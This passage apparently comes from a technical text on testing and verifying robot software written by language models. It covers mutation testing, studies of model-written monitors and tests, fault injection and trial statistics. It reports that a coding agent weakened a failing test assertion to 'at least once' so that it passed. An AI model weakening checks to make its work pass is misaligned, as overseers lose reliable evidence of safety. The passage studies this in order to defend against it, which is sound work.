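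Such counts also showed that 53% of the steel mill programs never changed the rolling speed in response to force or temperature on the test inputs. The best program contained a cautious branch that could never run, because an earlier line handled every case that would have reached it.

A set of conditions can also omit something important. In 81 simulated jobs, the best program exceeded the mill's limits on force or torque 13 times, compared with 4 times for a simple hand-written controller. The audit found no error because it checked only properties of the program's commands, not the forces those commands caused.

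The same program also got stuck in 5 of 42 jobs outside the range used to develop it. In one, the slab was 5.400015 millimetres thick, the target was 2 and the mask allowed a reduction of 3.4. The remaining 3.400015 millimetres just exceeded the mask, so the program requested a reduction of 0.5 millimetres instead of making its final pass. The simulator ignores reductions below one millimetre, so nothing changed and the program repeated the request until the job ended. None of the 11 properties in the audit could reveal this, because none required progress. Siboni and colleagues suggest adding a property that requires the program to remove at least one millimetre whenever at least that much remains and the mask allows it.

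### Planting faults on purpose

Mutation testing measures how good a set of tests is. A tool makes slightly changed copies of the code, called mutants, and runs the tests on each one. A test catches a mutant by failing on it, and if no test fails, the tests would probably also miss a real error of that kind.

Suppose a programmer tests the running example by replacing `nearest_person` with a stand-in that returns chosen distances. One test puts a person at 1.0 metre and expects the robot to stop. Another returns 4.0 metres and expects it to drive. Together they run every line of the loop. The table shows how these two tests and two further ones deal with three mutants:

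| Mutant | Person at 1.0 m | Person at 4.0 m | Person at 1.4 m | Person steps out at 1.0 m after one second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `<` becomes `>` in line 4 | Caught | Caught | Caught | Caught |
| 1.5 becomes 1.2 in line 1 | Missed | Missed | Caught | Missed |
| Line 3 moves above the loop | Missed | Missed | Missed | Caught |

The original two tests catch only one mutant in three. A test close to the limit catches the changed threshold, and a test in which the distance changes during the run catches the outdated reading.

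Together, the four tests catch all three mutants, but this doesn't show that 1.5 metres is enough. Mutation testing treats the original program as correct and measures whether the tests detect changes to it. To find out that the threshold is too short, the programmer needs a test in which somebody walks towards the robot.

### How good are checks that a model writes?

Researchers have used planted faults to measure the quality of checks written by language models. These studies cover ordinary software and computer chips, so they provide only indirect evidence about robots.

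*FlyCatcher* (Souza, Lou and colleagues, 2026) turns existing software tests into runtime monitors. A test covers one case, such as adding an item to a list, removing it and checking that the list is empty. The generated monitor has to work for any sequence of operations, so it keeps its own simple record of what the list should contain and compares this with the real list after each change. The model that writes the monitor is given the tests but not the code they exercise, because it might otherwise copy that code's errors into the monitor.

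The team started with 400 tests from four large Java systems that store or coordinate data. With Claude Sonnet 4, the method produced 334 monitors that passed an initial validation. Without feedback from failed attempts, it would have produced only 48. When the team ran each system's entire test suite, 300 of the 334 monitors raised no alarm, and the paper counts these as correct. However, a monitor that never raises an alarm would also pass this check.

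Planted faults give a better idea of what the monitors can detect. In Zookeeper, one of the systems, the existing tests ran the altered code in 3,366 mutants (copies of the program with a planted fault) but missed 1,822 of them. Adding 80 of the monitors caught 26 of those, or 1.4%. This figure understates the monitors' value because some mutants behave exactly like the original program, so no check can catch them. Souza and colleagues inspected 30 of the missed mutants and found 18 of this kind. If that share holds for the rest, the monitors caught between 3% and 4% of the real faults that the tests had missed.

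In five-minute trials on live systems, 44% of the Zookeeper monitors and 37% of the Cassandra monitors ran at least once. In Zookeeper, about one call in 33,000 raised an alarm, and the paper counts all of these alarms as false. A robot's guard with the same false-alarm rate, running ten times a second, would stop the robot needlessly about once an hour.

Ning, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Executable but Unfaithful*, examined the tests themselves. They took reference tests for 165 pieces of Java and Python code and removed the stand-ins for other components and the assertions about how the code calls those components. They then had six language models and three coding agents write the missing parts. To measure the result, the researchers planted faults, such as a repeated call, a missing call or two calls in the wrong order, and kept only those that the reference assertions caught.

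Generated tests that passed on the correct code caught an average of 70.85% of these faults in Java and 85.87% in Python. The coding agents could run their tests and repair them, which made far more of the Java tests pass. But the tests were no better at catching faults:

| Share of planted faults caught | Java | Python |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-v4-pro alone | 69% | 98% |
| Three agents that use the same model | 60% to 71% | 70% to 90% |

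The comparison isn't quite even, because each figure covers only tests that passed, and the agents got more of the difficult Java tests to pass. Still, one of the agents' repairs shows how a repair can weaken a test. The reference test for a program called Zipkin required exactly two calls to a function. Claude Code first asserted one call, and the test failed. It then changed the assertion to "at least once", which made the test pass but left it unable to detect extra calls.

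The same repair would be dangerous in the running example, where a good test requires a new camera image before every drive command. If an agent weakened that requirement to "at least one image", the test would accept the mutant that measures the distance once and drives all the way to the shelf. Ning and colleagues also found that giving agents ten minutes instead of five made more tests pass but did not bring their stand-ins and assertions closer to those in the reference tests.

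A check can be true of the code and still catch few faults. *AssertGen* (Lyu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4o to write assertions for chip designs. Between 76% and 85% of the assertions passed formal verification, counting proofs that hadn't finished after five hours as passes. On the four designs tested with planted faults, the assertions caught only 8% to 31% of the faults. For instance, an assertion that a distance is never negative may hold in every run and still miss an estimate that is four metres too high.

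### When one model writes the program, the guard and the tests

Suppose `nearest_person` returns centimetres, but a language model writes `d < 1.5` in the program as if it returned metres. The test replaces the neural network with a stand-in that returns 1.0 for a person one metre away, and the program stops as expected. The test also catches a mutant that reverses the comparison. On the robot, the real network returns 100 for the same person, and the robot drives on. The test misses the error because the program, the guard and the test all assume metres.

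Lyu and colleagues point out that assertions derived from faulty code may inherit its errors, and their method starts from the written specification instead. This helps only if the model understands the specification. Cohen and Peled, in *End-to-End AI Generated Runtime Verification from Natural Language Specification*, had language models translate rules from plain English into temporal logic, write a monitor for each rule and check their own work. In the translation step, GPT-3.5 got 10% of 30 difficult sentences right when it had a description of the logic but no examples, and a version trained on 570 examples got 30% right. Current models are much more capable, but one of the early errors shows how a monitor can check the wrong condition even if its code is correct. Without examples, the model tended to confuse "in the previous step" with "at some time in the past". If a rule requires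 a check for people in the step before each movement, the mistranslated version accepts a single check at the start of the run.

Engineers can reduce this risk by having people write the safety conditions and their tests, and by storing both where the coding agent can't edit them. If an agent has to write tests, it can write them from the specification before the program exists. A second model can review them, though different models often make the same mistakes. At least one test should use the real network with a person at a measured distance, which would expose the confusion between metres and centimetres.

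### Injecting faults into perception

Fault injection tests how well the program tolerates bad perception, which engineers can't test by replacing the network with a stand-in that always returns the right distance. They put a layer between the network and the program to corrupt the estimates in a controlled way. The layer can remove a person from the results, add a constant error, deliver old estimates or repeat the last image.

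The earlier stopping calculation predicts what the running example should withstand. At 1 m/s, with a person standing still and an otherwise perfect detector, the robot needs a threshold of 0.55 metres. Line 1 sets it to 1.5 metres, which leaves a margin of 0.95 metres:

| Injected fault | Largest fault the robot should withstand |
|---|---|
| Estimate too high | 0.95 metres |
| Person missed | 9 images in a row |
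| Images delayed | 0.95 seconds more than usual |
| Image frozen | 9 images in a row |

If the robot hits a padded dummy with an added error of only 0.5 metres, the calculation must have left something out, such as weak brakes or a slow camera.

All four faults use up the same margin, so engineers also need to test them in combination. If the estimate is 0.5 metres too high, the robot can withstand four missed images in a row instead of nine. If a person is walking towards the robot at 1.4 m/s, the robot has no margin.

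To test the network, engineers have to change its input images rather than its output, for example by adding glare, fog or a dark coat. They should also inject faults into the sensors that the guard uses. If somebody unplugs the laser scanner, `guarded_drive` should brake, but it will keep driving if the scanner's software returns the last valid distance.

### Searching for failures in simulation

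The possible combinations soon become too numerous to try one by one, but a search program can look for dangerous ones in simulation. It gives each run a score, such as the smallest distance between the robot and the person, and changes the conditions to lower that score. It might vary when the person steps out, how fast they walk, how bright the corridor is and how late the images arrive. If the distance reaches zero, the search has found a collision, which engineers can keep as a test for later versions.

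Searching for failures in a simulator finds rare ones much faster than random trials, but it doesn't show how often they occur. If a search finds 50 collisions in 1,000 runs, the failure rate in normal use may be far below 5%, because the search favors conditions likely to cause collisions. If it finds none, it may still have missed some. The simulator can also leave out a condition that matters, such as a wet floor.

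### What a series of successes proves

To estimate a failure rate, engineers need trials drawn at random from the conditions in which the robot will work. If the true failure rate is *p*, the probability that *n* independent trials all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on *p* is the rate at which this probability is 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

| Trials without a failure | Failure rate is below, with 95% confidence |
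|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

If one of the 300 trials fails, the limit rises to about 1.6%. Getting it back to 1% takes 473 trials in total, with no further failures.

A limit of 1% is weak for a robot that works near people. If the robot meets somebody in its path 50 times a day, a 1% failure rate would mean a failure every two days. To show with 95% confidence that failures happen less than once in ten years, engineers would need about 550,000 encounters without a failure. No team will stage that many with a real robot, so a claim this strong has to depend partly on proofs or simulation, and on the assumptions behind them.

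The trials must also include the dangerous situation. If somebody is in the way in only 5% of ordinary runs, 300 runs include about 15 encounters, so the upper limit on the failure rate per encounter is 18%.

Independence is harder to achieve. Suppose engineers do 30 runs in each of ten corridors, and whether the robot fails depends entirely on the corridor's lighting. The 300 runs then provide no more information than ten, and the limit is 26%. Varying the people, clothing, lighting and floors between runs gives more information than repeating the same run.

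### What to recheck after each rewrite

The limit applies only to the version that the engineers tested. If a language model rewrites the program after 300 successful trials, those trials don't count for the new version, because it may take the robot into situations that the old one avoided.

Engineers can preserve some of the evidence by testing the guard separately from the program. In trials of `guarded_drive`, they can replace the generated program with one that sends random commands and often requests full speed towards an obstacle. If the guard stops the robot every time, this is also evidence that it will work with later programs, as long as they can't bypass the guard and their commands are no more demanding than the test commands.

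| Change | What to repeat | What still holds |
|---|---|---|
| A language model rewrites the program but not the guard | Search for unguarded paths, program tests, simulations | Proofs and separate trials of the guard |
| A language model rewrites the guard | All proofs, tests and trials that involve the guard | Error rates measured for the network |
| Somebody retrains the network | Error measurements, tests with the real network, trials of any guard that uses it | Proofs about the guard's code |
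| The robot gets new brakes or a higher speed limit | Stopping calculation, proofs that use it, trials on the robot | Search for unguarded paths |

The software checks are fast enough to repeat after every rewrite. The audit of the steel-mill programs took a median of 0.05 seconds per program. By contrast, 300 trials on a real robot take five hours even if each lasts only a minute.
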